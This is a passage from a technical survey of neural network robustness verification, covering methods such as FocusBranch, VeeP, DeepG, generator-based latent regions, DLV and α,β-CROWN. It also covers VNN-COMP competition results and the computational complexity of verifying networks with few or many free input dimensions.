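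Both branching rules help on some networks. On one fully connected network with 70 candidates at $t = 5$, FocusBranch verified 61. It verified 56 when it always started at level $t$, and 49 when it started at level 0 and only added pixels one at a time.

Small differences between tools can be due to chance, because the choice of block sizes depends on measured times, which vary. In the test without batching, FocusBranch verified 15 instances on the same network and CoVerD with the improved bound verified 18. In a repeat with the same settings, FocusBranch verified 18 and CoVerD verified 12. Deng and colleagues have since smoothed the estimates, and the newer version chose the same plan every time in their tests.

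Network size remains a constraint. On the largest MNIST network, which has 34,688 neurons, FocusBranch verified eight of nine candidates at $t = 3$, with a one-hour limit per candidate and an average time of 793 seconds. On CIFAR-10, where three pixels contain nine colour values, it verified four of five candidates at $t = 3$.

### When many pixels change

The savings depend on $t$ being small. Going from five pixels to six multiplies the number of sets by about 130, to $3.2 \times 10^{14}$, and FocusBranch's success rate on candidates fell from 86.6% to 56.8%.

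A proof for five pixels allows those pixels to take any value, but it doesn't cover an image in which six pixels change, however slightly. Camera noise or a small change in lighting can alter every pixel at once. In the box region for such changes, all 784 pixels of an MNIST image may change, so $t$ is 784. The only block that contains all the changed pixels is the whole image, so covering the region with blocks leaves the original problem unchanged. FocusBranch's levels don't help either, because with $t = 784$ its bound subtracts the drop of every pixel, which gives the ordinary bound for a box.

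## Regions described by a few learned or semantic coordinates

Covering methods can't handle a change in lighting because it alters every pixel at once. But the pixel values change together, so one number can describe how much they have all changed. A verifier can then search over that number instead of over the pixels.

### Placing a map in front of the network

Let $\kappa$ be a list of $d$ coordinates that range over a box $B$, and let $g$ be a map that turns each $\kappa$ into a full input with $n$ dimensions. The region $R$ contains every input $g(\kappa)$ with $\kappa$ in $B$. Placing $g$ in front of the network gives a combined function with only $d$ inputs, and

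$$\min_{x \in R} m(x) = \min_{\kappa \in B} m(g(\kappa)).$$

This equation holds for any network. It needs no assumption about independence because the verifier lets all $d$ coordinates vary together.

Suppose a brightness change adds the same amount $b$, between 0 and 0.1, to all 784 pixels of an image. One coordinate replaces 784. If a first-layer neuron has weights $w_p$ and its input is $u_0$ for the original image, its input for the brightened image is

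$$u_0 + b \sum_p w_p.$$

A verifier could instead give each pixel its own interval of width 0.1. The resulting box contains every brightened image, so a proof for the box would be valid. But the box also contains images that no brightness change produces, such as one in which only every second pixel brightens. If half of the neuron's weights are 0.05 and the other half are −0.05, they sum to zero, so changing the brightness doesn't change the neuron's input. That input can still move by 1.96 in either direction over the box, and the proof may fail because of images outside the region.

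The map also makes input splitting practical again. Halving the interval of $b$ halves the range of all 784 pixels and creates only two pieces, whereas halving each pixel's range separately would create $2^{784}$.

### How VeeP chooses its splits

Semantify-NN, an early tool of this kind, adds the map to the network as extra layers. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) builds on this idea. In this paper, "feature" means a visual property such as brightness, contrast, hue, saturation or lightness, not a group of pixels. The paper's tool, VeeP, looks for the largest $\delta$ for which the network is provably robust to changes of up to $\delta$ in such a property.

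VeeP starts at the original image and proves one piece of the interval after another. Earlier methods chose the pieces by uniform splitting or branch-and-bound. Uniform splitting uses pieces of one fixed size, which may be too large to verify or so small that the proof takes too long. Branch-and-bound tries the whole interval first and halves any piece it can't verify, so it wastes time on pieces that are too large.

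VeeP predicts a good size for the next piece from two curves:

$$V(\delta) = \alpha\,\delta\, e^{-\beta \delta}, \qquad S(\delta) = a + b\, e^{c\delta}.$$

The first estimates proof speed, the length proved divided by the time taken. This speed peaks at piece length $\delta = 1/\beta$, because verification time grows roughly exponentially for large pieces. The second estimates the lower bound on the margin that the verifier will return. VeeP chooses the length with the highest estimated speed among those whose estimated bound is positive. If $\beta = 100$, speed peaks at length 0.01. But if the estimated bound is $S(\delta) = 1.6 - 0.1e^{400\delta}$, it is positive only up to about 0.0069, so VeeP chooses a piece slightly shorter than that.

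VeeP fits the curves using its most recent steps and the exact margin at the current starting point, which it computes by running the network once. For example, for an ImageNet photograph with a target brightness change of 0.2, the first two pieces had preset lengths of 0.0001 and 0.001. VeeP then predicted a length of 0.0028 for the third, and the verifier proved that piece.

As in Calzone, a bad prediction only wastes time, because a sound verifier still has to prove every piece. When a piece fails, VeeP tries a smaller one, down to a length of 0.00001. If that fails too, VeeP treats the piece as containing an adversarial example. The proved part of the interval is therefore certain to be safe, but VeeP hasn't proved that it can't be extended, because the verifier's bounds may be too loose.

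Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested networks with 50,000 to 600,000 neurons. For each image, they used a grid search to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification, then measured how much of the interval up to that point each method could prove safe. On the smaller networks, they report that VeeP proved 96% of the interval on average in 29 minutes, compared with 74% in 54 minutes for branch-and-bound and 73% in 62 minutes for uniform splitting. The abstract gives a combined figure of 73% in 58 minutes for the latter two methods.

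| Images and change | VeeP | Branch-and-bound | Uniform splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, lightness | 100%, 11 min | 100%, 46 min | 76%, 33 min |
| CIFAR-10, brightness and contrast | 96%, 73 min | 49%, 145 min | 30%, 164 min |
| ImageNet, saturation | 97%, 28 min | 79%, 69 min | 71%, 75 min |
| ImageNet, hue | 78%, 41 min | 25%, 67 min | 37%, 68 min |
| ImageNet, lightness | 93%, 65 min | 17%, 83 min | 52%, 71 min |

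With no time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as branch-and-bound and 10.2 times as fast as uniform splitting. It took 1.2 times as long as a hypothetical method that always picks the best next piece.

A second coordinate makes the problem much harder because VeeP then has to cover a rectangle with small squares instead of a line with short pieces. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, verifying brightness alone took 8 minutes on one GPU, while verifying brightness and contrast together took 73 minutes on eight. VeeP supports at most two properties at once.

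### Rotation and camera movement

Brightness moves each pixel value along a straight line. When an image rotates, each pixel takes its value from a different place in the original, so the value can rise and fall as the angle changes. DeepG, a 2019 method, encloses each pixel $p$ between two linear functions of the angle $\theta$:

$$\underline{A}_p\theta + \underline{B}_p \le g_p(\theta) \le \overline{A}_p\theta + \overline{B}_p.$$

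Unlike separate intervals, these limits preserve much of the connection between pixels, because they all depend on the same angle. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, explain how DeepG finds the lower line:

1. Calculate the pixel's value at a sample of angles and fit a line that lies below all of them, with the smallest possible average gap.
2. Find a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the gap.
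3. Cut the range of angles into short intervals of width $w$. Within each one, the gap can't be smaller than its value at the midpoint minus $Lw/2$. If this is negative anywhere, lower the line by the largest shortfall.

Super-DeepG replaces DeepG's optimisation solver and step-by-step search with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. In a test on MNIST rotations of up to 30° in either direction, the network classified 98 of 100 images correctly, and both tools verified all 98. Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds per image and DeepG took 210.72, though DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. The number of images verified depended on how finely the rotation range was split. With pieces of 6° instead of 1°, both tools verified only 86 images.

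The extra speed lets Super-DeepG verify larger problems. On TinyImageNet, it verified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5°, using a network without special training for rotations. The competing tool FGV verified 10% before it ran out of memory.

Rotating an image within its plane can't represent a camera that turns to one side. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extend the method to camera movement around flat objects such as road signs. Two views of a flat surface are related by a homography, a map that keeps straight lines straight and is described by a 3 by 3 matrix. They derive this matrix from six numbers, three for the camera's position and three for its orientation.

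These networks provably tolerate little camera movement. For sideways turns of up to 5°, Durand and colleagues verified 25% of MNIST images and 7% of CIFAR-10 images. On MNIST, the share was 76% for turns of up to 1° and zero for turns of up to 10°. They verified no traffic-sign images for any of the six movements, though 178 of those checks ran out of time. For a network that judges whether a runway is visible to a landing aircraft, they verified 16% of images for movements of up to 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of up to 1°.

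The benchmark tests varied one of the six numbers at a time, so they don't cover a camera that turns and moves at the same time. The outcome also depends on how the map $g$ fills the part of the new image that falls outside the original photograph when the camera turns. For turns of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, the verified share was 34% when that part was filled with black and 42% when it was filled with a reflection of the image.

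### Blur

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. The grid of weights is called a kernel. The blurred image is a linear function of these weights, so a single linear layer in front of the network represents the blur exactly.

Brückner and Lomuscio, in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, use parameterised kernels to vary the strength of camera shake, box blur and sharpening. With input splitting, their method verified robustness on several standard benchmarks where the baseline method verified nothing.

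A single strength parameter changes all the weights of a blur kernel in a fixed proportion. In a horizontal motion blur of strength $z$, for example, the middle row of a 3 by 3 kernel is $z/3$, $1 - 2z/3$ and $z/3$. Varying $z$ never produces a blur at a slightly different angle. In *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, Duong, Nguyen and colleagues therefore give each weight its own coordinate, up to 25 for a 5 by 5 kernel. Their tool, VeriDou, can also add separate noise to every pixel.

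Across five networks, VeriDou found misclassified images in 65% to 99% of cases when it combined blur and noise. Noise alone produced them in at most 20% of cases, and restricted blurs in at most 53%. These percentages include only images that stayed visually similar to the original by a standard measure.

A larger region contains more errors, and some of the added blurs are unrealistic. To cover motion blur at every angle from 0° to 45°, Duong and colleagues let 11 weights each range from 0 to 1/5. The weights can then add up to anything from 0 to 2.2, but a blur preserves brightness only if its weights add up to 1. Adding noise also adds a coordinate for each pixel. For an MNIST image and a full 5 by 5 kernel, the region has 809 coordinates, more than the image's 784 pixels.

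### Coordinates learned from data

No simple formula describes how a face looks from another angle or how a road looks in different weather. A neural network can learn these changes from examples, and a verifier can then analyse that network together with the one that receives its output.

Sometimes a formula exists but is hard for a verifier to handle. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes a wildfire detector whose sensor blurs small targets according to a nonlinear formula from the manufacturer. The developers trained a network to approximate this formula. It maps four numbers (two for position, one for the blur's spread and one for intensity) to a 5 by 5 pixel patch. They argue that the approximation error is negligible compared with sensor noise, but extending the proof from the approximation to the manufacturer's formula would require a proven bound on that error.

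When there is no formula, researchers use a generator, a network that turns a few latent coordinates into a whole image. One way to get a generator is to train an autoencoder, whose encoder compresses an image into latent coordinates and whose decoder reconstructs the image from them. The decoder then serves as the generator. Another way is to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which the generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

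*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applies this to controllers that steer from camera images. A GAN generates each image from the vehicle's state, such as its position, and latent coordinates for everything else that affects the image. Joining the GAN to the controller gives one network that maps these few numbers to a steering action, and ordinary verifiers can handle that network.

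Later work on controllers uses the same construction. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the generator turns four latent coordinates and one state value into a 32 by 32 image, so five inputs replace 1,024. The generator in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) produces 8 by 16 images and has ten latent coordinates for variations such as lighting and road texture. A smaller generator was then trained to imitate it, because verification with the original took too much computation. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) instead uses an autoencoder, groups the latent coordinates by the control action they lead to, and checks the resulting regions with α,β-CROWN.

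### Turning a head along a line

*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) verifies a classifier on faces. Its autoencoders have 32 or 64 latent coordinates and produce 64 by 64 pixel images. The region is only a line segment in the latent space, for example from the encoding of a photograph to the encoding of its mirror image. Decoding the points between them shows the head gradually turning.

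Ordinary bound propagation fails here because it encloses the images in a convex set, and any convex set that contains the images at both ends of the segment also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, a blurred double face. A ReLU network turns a line segment into a chain of straight segments that bends wherever a neuron changes state. ApproxLine, a tool by Mirman and colleagues, instead tracks this chain through the decoder (74,128 neurons) and the classifier (24,676 neurons). To save memory, it replaces groups of short segments with boxes.

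The classifier detects 40 attributes, such as "bald" and "young". For one turning head, ApproxLine proved that 32 of the 40 stayed the same along the whole segment. For an added mustache, it proved this for 30. It can also bound the fraction of a segment on which an attribute stays the same. For "no beard", the fraction was between 83.522% and 83.528%. These proofs cover the decoder and classifier together, so if an attribute changes, either network could be the cause.

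### Keeping the decoder out of the proof

A more realistic decoder is usually larger, which makes the combined network harder to verify. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) avoids this by attaching the latent space to a hidden layer of the classifier. An extra layer, the encoding head, turns the hidden activation into latent coordinates. This layer is invertible, so the verifier can map a latent region back to hidden activations and check only the classifier's remaining layers. The decoder is needed only for training and for displaying counterexamples.

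They compared the two designs on a network that classifies faces by gender, using 100 segments between pairs of head poses. The table shows results for 64 by 64 images.

| Design | Latent coordinates | Proved safe | Average time per proof | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder before the network | 32 | 61 | 6.8 s | 0 |
| Deeper decoder before the network | 32 | 64 | 22.3 s | 7 |
| Largest decoder before the network | 32 | 0 | none | 58 |
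| Invertible head | 32 | 99 | 0.4 s | 0 |
| Invertible head | 392 | 91 | 2.7 s | 0 |

The largest decoder produced the most realistic images of the three but led to no proofs. The invertible head also worked with larger classifiers. On ResNet18 networks for faces, traffic signs and everyday objects, with 256 latent coordinates, Hanspal and Lomuscio proved 94 to 96 of 100 segments safe.

The designs check different sets of inputs, so the higher numbers don't mean the classifier is more robust. With 32 latent coordinates, the invertible-head proof covers 64 activations, compared with about 5,000 for the small decoder.

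Latent counterexamples need an extra check because the decoder doesn't exactly reverse the encoder. On faces, only 34% of them decoded to an image that the classifier also got wrong. A short search around the others found a misclassified image in every case.

### What the generator leaves out

The main objection to all these methods is that their proofs cover only inputs the map can produce. In the extreme case, a generator that always returned the same correctly classified face would make any classifier look robust. Hanspal and Lomuscio describe a more likely case. If the decoder fails to reproduce a variation such as glasses, verification may wrongly suggest that the variation doesn't affect the classifier.

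To measure how much the generator misses, Katz and colleagues look, for each training image, for the closest image that the generator can produce. A verifier can solve this optimisation problem. The distance could also extend the proof to real inputs, through the same Lipschitz argument that DeepGame uses for images between grid points. If every real input of interest lies within a distance $\rho$ of a generated image, all these inputs are safe as long as the margin on the generated images exceeds $K\rho$, where $K$ again limits how fast the margin can change. But distances measured on training images don't limit how far an unseen photograph may be from the nearest generated image.

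The invertible head partly addresses the objection. Its proof applies to every image whose latent coordinates fall in the region, including images that the decoder can't generate. Running the encoder on a photograph shows whether the proof covers it. But nothing guarantees that photographs of a turning head stay inside the region between its two end poses. Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that they don't solve this problem and measure how far the encodings of intermediate poses lie from the segment.

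Another reply is that there is nothing better to verify against. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established mathematical model describes all the images a camera might encounter. A region that lets each pixel's value vary slightly has exact limits, but it leaves out almost every change of viewpoint. Hanspal and Lomuscio recommend learned regions mainly for changes that are hard to define mathematically. They argue that a proof is worth more than tests with the same generator because it covers the infinitely many inputs in a latent region.

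This is a good reason to prefer a proof to samples from the same generator, but the proof gives strong evidence about the variations that the generator reproduces well and none about the others. Errors are easier to interpret because a network that misclassifies a generated image has really failed on that image, although the image may be unrealistic.

### Why independent latent coordinates can still interact

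A variational autoencoder is an autoencoder trained so that its latent coordinates roughly follow a chosen distribution, called the prior. Under the usual prior, the coordinates are statistically independent and each has a bell-shaped distribution around zero. This helps in choosing the region to verify. For example, if 32 coordinates follow the prior exactly, a box extending three standard deviations on either side of zero in each coordinate contains about 92% of the distribution.

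But coordinates that are independent in this sense can still interact in the classifier. Head angle and lighting may be unrelated in the data, yet the network may fail only when both change.

Latent coordinates therefore have to vary together in the proof, just as pixels do. Hanspal and Lomuscio varied one coordinate at a time and found that many of the coordinates trained to represent a specific change were provably safe over almost their entire range. When they varied all 32 together, the largest change they could verify was 0.01 in each coordinate, and they succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases. Interaction between coordinates is only one possible reason for the weaker result, since the other coordinates can change the class by themselves and bounds become looser as more coordinates vary.

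## How many input dimensions have been verified

A claim that a method "scales to thousands of dimensions" is ambiguous. It may refer to the network's inputs, the dimensions left free in the region, or the dimensions that vary together in a single check. For example, a proof about a classifier with thousands of inputs can involve only 32 latent coordinates.

The number of inputs a network takes can be much larger than the number a verification test varies. In their report on the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues list 792 inputs for a benchmark in which a generator slants a handwritten digit and a classifier labels the result. But 784 of these are the pixels of a fixed image, so only the eight latent coordinates vary. Another benchmark predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts from 400 to 800 sensor values, and its robustness tests change only 2 to 16 of them.

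The number of dimensions that vary together matters when a method splits the region. A search of 30 features with five dimensions each involves 150 free dimensions, but each check varies only five. Whether the checks together form a proof depends on the method, so these counts mean little without a statement of what it guarantees.

### DLV's experiments on images

Huang and colleagues write that features let DLV handle networks with "hundreds, and even thousands, of dimensions". In their main image experiments, the free dimensions were neurons in an early hidden layer, not pixels. They ran DLV on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

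| Images | Network inputs | Neurons allowed to vary | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | up to 150 | Class change in most examples |
| MNIST | 784 | up to 40 | Images reported safe in every layer |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 25 to 145 | Safe in the smaller regions, class change at 145 |
| ImageNet (VGG16) | 150,528 | up to 20,000 | One street sign misclassified, one reported safe |

The first hidden layer of the MNIST network has 21,632 neurons, so 150 is 0.7% of them. Each selected neuron's value could change by 1 in either direction. For most images, DLV found a class change after altering at most 100 neurons, and for some, fewer than 30. Finding the change took up to several minutes per image. With a limit of 40 neurons, DLV sometimes reached the output layer without finding an error and reported the network safe.

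In the CIFAR-10 experiment, DLV's safety verdict depended on how many neurons were free to vary. Huang and colleagues kept the network and the original image fixed and raised the number of free neurons in steps from 25 to 145. DLV reported that the smaller regions were safe, but in the largest it found an altered image that the network classified as a truck. In further tests with 500 free neurons, finding a misclassified image took between a few seconds and 20 minutes.

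VGG16 has 138 million parameters, and its second layer has 3,211,264 neurons. The verifier DLV could vary 20,000 of these neurons, or 0.6%. For one of two street sign images, it changed the network's answer to "bird house" by altering 6,346 neurons. For the other, it found no error and reported the image safe.

That "safe" verdict covers very little of the region. If each free neuron can go down one step, stay or go up one step, the grid has $3^{20{,}000}$ points, or about $10^{9{,}542}$. With five neurons per feature, a single path covers 4,000 slices of 243 points each, or at most 972,000 activations. The verdict means that none of these activations changed the class. The search leaves out nearly all combinations of changes to different features and holds the other 3,191,264 neurons fixed.

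It also doesn't correspond to any range of pixel values. VGG16 uses 3-by-3 filters, and this layer has 64 channels, so one pixel can affect at least 576 of its neurons. There may be no image that changes only the selected neurons.

Huang and colleagues resized German traffic signs to 32 by 32 pixels and found errors on them using DLV's multi-path search. The search took about 20 minutes to alter a stop sign so that the network classified it as a 30 speed limit with 79% confidence. It took seconds to alter an 80 speed limit sign so that the network classified it as a 30 with 99% confidence.

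### DLV against two attacks

Huang and colleagues compared DLV with two attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and JSMA, on 500 random MNIST images. FGSM shifts every pixel by the same amount, each in the direction that most increases the network's error under a linear approximation. JSMA is the derivative-based attack from the comparison with SafeCV. DLV searched the first hidden layer along a single path.

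| Method | Setting | Images with an error found | Average Euclidean distance | Average Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | shift of 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| FGSM | shift of 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| FGSM | shift of 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 75 neurons | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DLV | 150 neurons | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV | 450 neurons | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| JSMA | change of 0.1 per pixel | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
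| JSMA | change of 0.4 per pixel | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The distances must be rescaled, since a sum of changes can't be smaller than the Euclidean distance. They therefore can't be compared with DeepGame's.

At success rates above 97%, JSMA found the misclassified images closest to the originals, and FGSM found the most distant. DLV took one to two minutes per image, while JSMA took about ten minutes but tried all ten classes as targets. On one image of a 7, DLV's multi-path search directly on pixels found a misclassified image at a Euclidean distance of 0.14, compared with 0.17 for JSMA.

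The table also shows that failing to find an error doesn't prove an image is robust. With 75 free neurons, DLV found no error for 47.7% of the images. JSMA found one for 99%, so at least 46.7% of the images had an error that DLV missed. Many of these errors may lie outside DLV's regions, but a user who took DLV's failure to find an error as proof of robustness would still be misled.

### Reachability analysis with few free dimensions

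DeepGO, by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), varies all the free dimensions together, so it doesn't need independent features. It uses the Lipschitz limits described earlier to compute the range of values an output can take over a region, which is called reachability analysis.

The number of runs depends on how many inputs may change, and only indirectly on how many neurons the network has. A larger network makes each run slower, and may need more runs if its Lipschitz constant is larger. Letting more inputs change adds far more computation. If searching one dimension takes 30 runs, and each of the 30 values tried requires a new search of the next dimension, two dimensions take 900 runs and ten take about $5.9 \times 10^{14}$.

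DeepGO can analyse a very large image network when three pixels vary, but not when hundreds do. With a valid Lipschitz constant, it computes the output range to within a chosen error.

### Where verification stood in 2025 and 2026

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, is the best evidence of what general verifiers can do. α,β-CROWN won in 2025 and 2026. In 2026, it decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track (93.8%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. But almost a third of those instances come from the safenlp benchmark, which has only 30 input dimensions.

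The next table shows α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on image benchmarks with many inputs and on Collins Aerospace, the benchmark with the most inputs.

| Benchmark | Network inputs | Instances | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins Aerospace | about 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| VGGNet16 (ImageNet photographs) | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
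| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| YOLO (object detection) | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Metaroom (indoor objects) | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |

The largest number of inputs in any proof is 150,528. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGGNet16 regions, which range from one altered pixel to changes in every input value, with a time limit that averaged 20 minutes per region. Vibecheck proved 16, while PyRAT and NeuralSAT each proved 15. These are proofs about regions of images, unlike DLV's verdict on the same kind of network. But Ladner and colleagues don't give the size of the changes, and a region with 150,528 free dimensions can be easy to verify if each value can change only slightly.

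The Collins Aerospace benchmark has 1.2 million input dimensions, but it doesn't raise this record because all six of its properties are false. A single counterexample is enough to disprove a property, however many dimensions the region has.

A high-dimensional region can be very narrow. Metaroom's regions are boxes in which every pixel may vary, but only within limits derived from tiny camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. For the vision transformers, each input may change by 1/255, which is one step in the pixel values of an ordinary image file.

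The proved shares don't describe typical images either, because the organisers of the TinyImageNet, CIFAR-100 and vision transformer benchmarks removed images that simple bound propagation could already verify. For a broader sample, Ladner and colleagues report tests of α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network, with every pixel allowed to vary and a limit of 1,000 seconds each. These networks were prepared for verification through certified training, which rewards provable robustness as well as accuracy.

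| Images and largest change per value | Network | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

With 3,072 free dimensions and small changes, a verifier can prove about two-thirds of test images robust if the network was trained for it. Allowing larger changes greatly reduces accuracy. The wide network was slightly more accurate than the standard one, but the verifier proved fewer images robust for it, partly because more checks timed out.

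### Which methods the competition tools use

None of the 13 tool descriptions from 2026 mentions sorting the input dimensions into features and checking them separately. The leading tools, including Vibecheck, which came second that year, combine bound propagation with branch-and-bound in various forms.

α,β-CROWN also discards parts of a region once it has proved them safe. Kaulen and colleagues describe this addition, called Clip-and-Verify, in their report on the 2025 competition. On one family of control problems, it reduced both the problem size and the running time by more than half. It shrinks the region without assuming anything about how the dimensions interact.

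NNV has a method that scales to larger inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, returns "unknown" for networks with more than 21,201 inputs.

Even tools designed to produce proofs make mistakes. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported all 200 instances proved, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. But the benchmark leaves out most images with known adversarial examples, so few of its instances could expose a false proof. On other benchmarks, ACT had ten incorrect results or missing counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark with about 12,000 inputs and deliberately hidden counterexamples.

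### Why a few free dimensions can already be hard

Koller and colleagues note that verification is undecidable in general. For ReLU networks it is NP-complete, and a benchmark in the competition shows why by turning logic problems into networks with one hidden layer.

The problems are 3-SAT formulas. Each consists of clauses such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. The network has one input per variable, ranging from 0 for false to 1 for true. The following construction has the same size as the benchmark's networks. For the clause above, it uses the neuron

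$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3),$$

which equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The first output, $y_1$, is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only when every clause holds. The second output rules out values between 0 and 1:

$$y_2 = \sum_i \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)\big).$$

Each term is zero when $x_i$ is 0 or 1, and positive in between. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input in the box gives $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$. With $v$ variables and $c$ clauses, the network has $v$ inputs and $c + 2v$ hidden neurons.

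A verifier that handled all such networks in polynomial time would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, proving that P equals NP. But this concerns the worst case, and in 2026 four tools decided all 100 instances of the benchmark, which have up to 100 variables.

The construction used to support a stronger conclusion, that verification needs exponential time in the number of free inputs. This followed from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT needs exponential time in the number of variables, because each variable becomes one free input. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), Lance Fortnow describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis that month with a machine-checked proof, so the construction no longer supports this lower bound.

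The NP-completeness result still holds because it never depended on the hypothesis, and whether P equals NP remains open. The refutation doesn't directly provide a faster verifier either, since the construction turns formulas into networks and a faster verifier would need the reverse. Even a verifier that needed only $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps for $n$ free inputs would be impractical for large images, because it would take 268 million steps for 784 inputs but about $10^{117}$ for 150,528.

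### When the number of inputs is fixed

A different question is how hard verification remains when the network is large but only a few inputs vary. Suppose one hidden layer has $N$ ReLUs and two inputs are free. Each ReLU changes state along a line, and $N$ lines cut the plane into at most

$$1 + N + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

pieces. For 1,000 ReLUs this is 500,501, and a verifier can check them all because the network is linear on each piece. With five free inputs, there can be about $8 \times 10^{12}$ pieces. For $d$ free inputs, the number grows roughly as $N^d$, so the work is polynomial in the size of the network for any fixed $d$, but $d$ is in the exponent.

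Parameterized complexity studies whether an algorithm can avoid this by running in time equal to some function of $d$, however large, multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) limits how hard several such problems can be by placing them in the class W[P]. One of them is positivity, the problem of deciding whether the output is positive for some input.

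The proof uses a short certificate that identifies $d + 1$ corners of one linear piece. The average of these corners lies inside the piece, and running the network there shows which ReLUs are active, which gives the linear function on the whole piece. The same paper proves that for networks with a single input, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the output takes every real value. Neither result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

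There are two kinds of lower bounds in terms of $d$. The weaker kind, a proof of W[1]-hardness, shows that if $d$ could be removed from the exponent, the same could be done for many other problems where it seems impossible. Such proofs remain valid without the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was one reason to believe that it is impossible for those problems, but refuting it doesn't show that it is possible. The stronger kind states that the exponent must grow in proportion to $d$, and bounds of this kind that assumed the hypothesis no longer have a basis.

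### The methods compared

The table gives an example of how many input dimensions each method has handled, using results from this and earlier sections. "Varied together" is the number of free dimensions that can change within one check.

| Method and example | Network inputs | Free dimensions | Varied together | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input splitting, ACAS Xu | 5 | 5 | 5 | Proof for any network |
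| DLV, MNIST | 784 | up to 150 hidden neurons | 5 | Misclassified images are real, but "safe" is not a proof |
| DLV, VGG16 | 150,528 | up to 20,000 hidden neurons | 5 | The same |
| SafeCV, traffic lights | 37,632 | 37,632 | Any number, one image at a time | Finds errors but proves nothing safe in practice |
| DeepGame, MNIST | 784 | 784 | Any number, on a grid | Safe radius between 0.012 and 2.84; the lower bound covers only grid images |
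| DeepGO | Any number | A few | All free dimensions | Output range within a chosen error, given a valid Lipschitz constant |
| Neural additive models, Breast Cancer | 30 | 26 on average | 1 when ranking inputs, then all free inputs | Proof, but only for additive models |
| FocusBranch, mainly MNIST | 784 | 784, with at most 6 changed | Up to 6 | Proof for any network; succeeded on 56.8% of candidates with 6 changes |
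| VeeP, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1 or 2 visual properties | 1 or 2 | Proof for changes in those properties only |
| Invertible head, faces | 64 by 64 pixels | 1 position on a latent segment | 1 | Proof for images whose latent coordinates lie on the segment |
| α,β-CROWN, VGGNet16 | 150,528 | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | All free dimensions | Proof; 18 of 18 regions, size of changes not reported |
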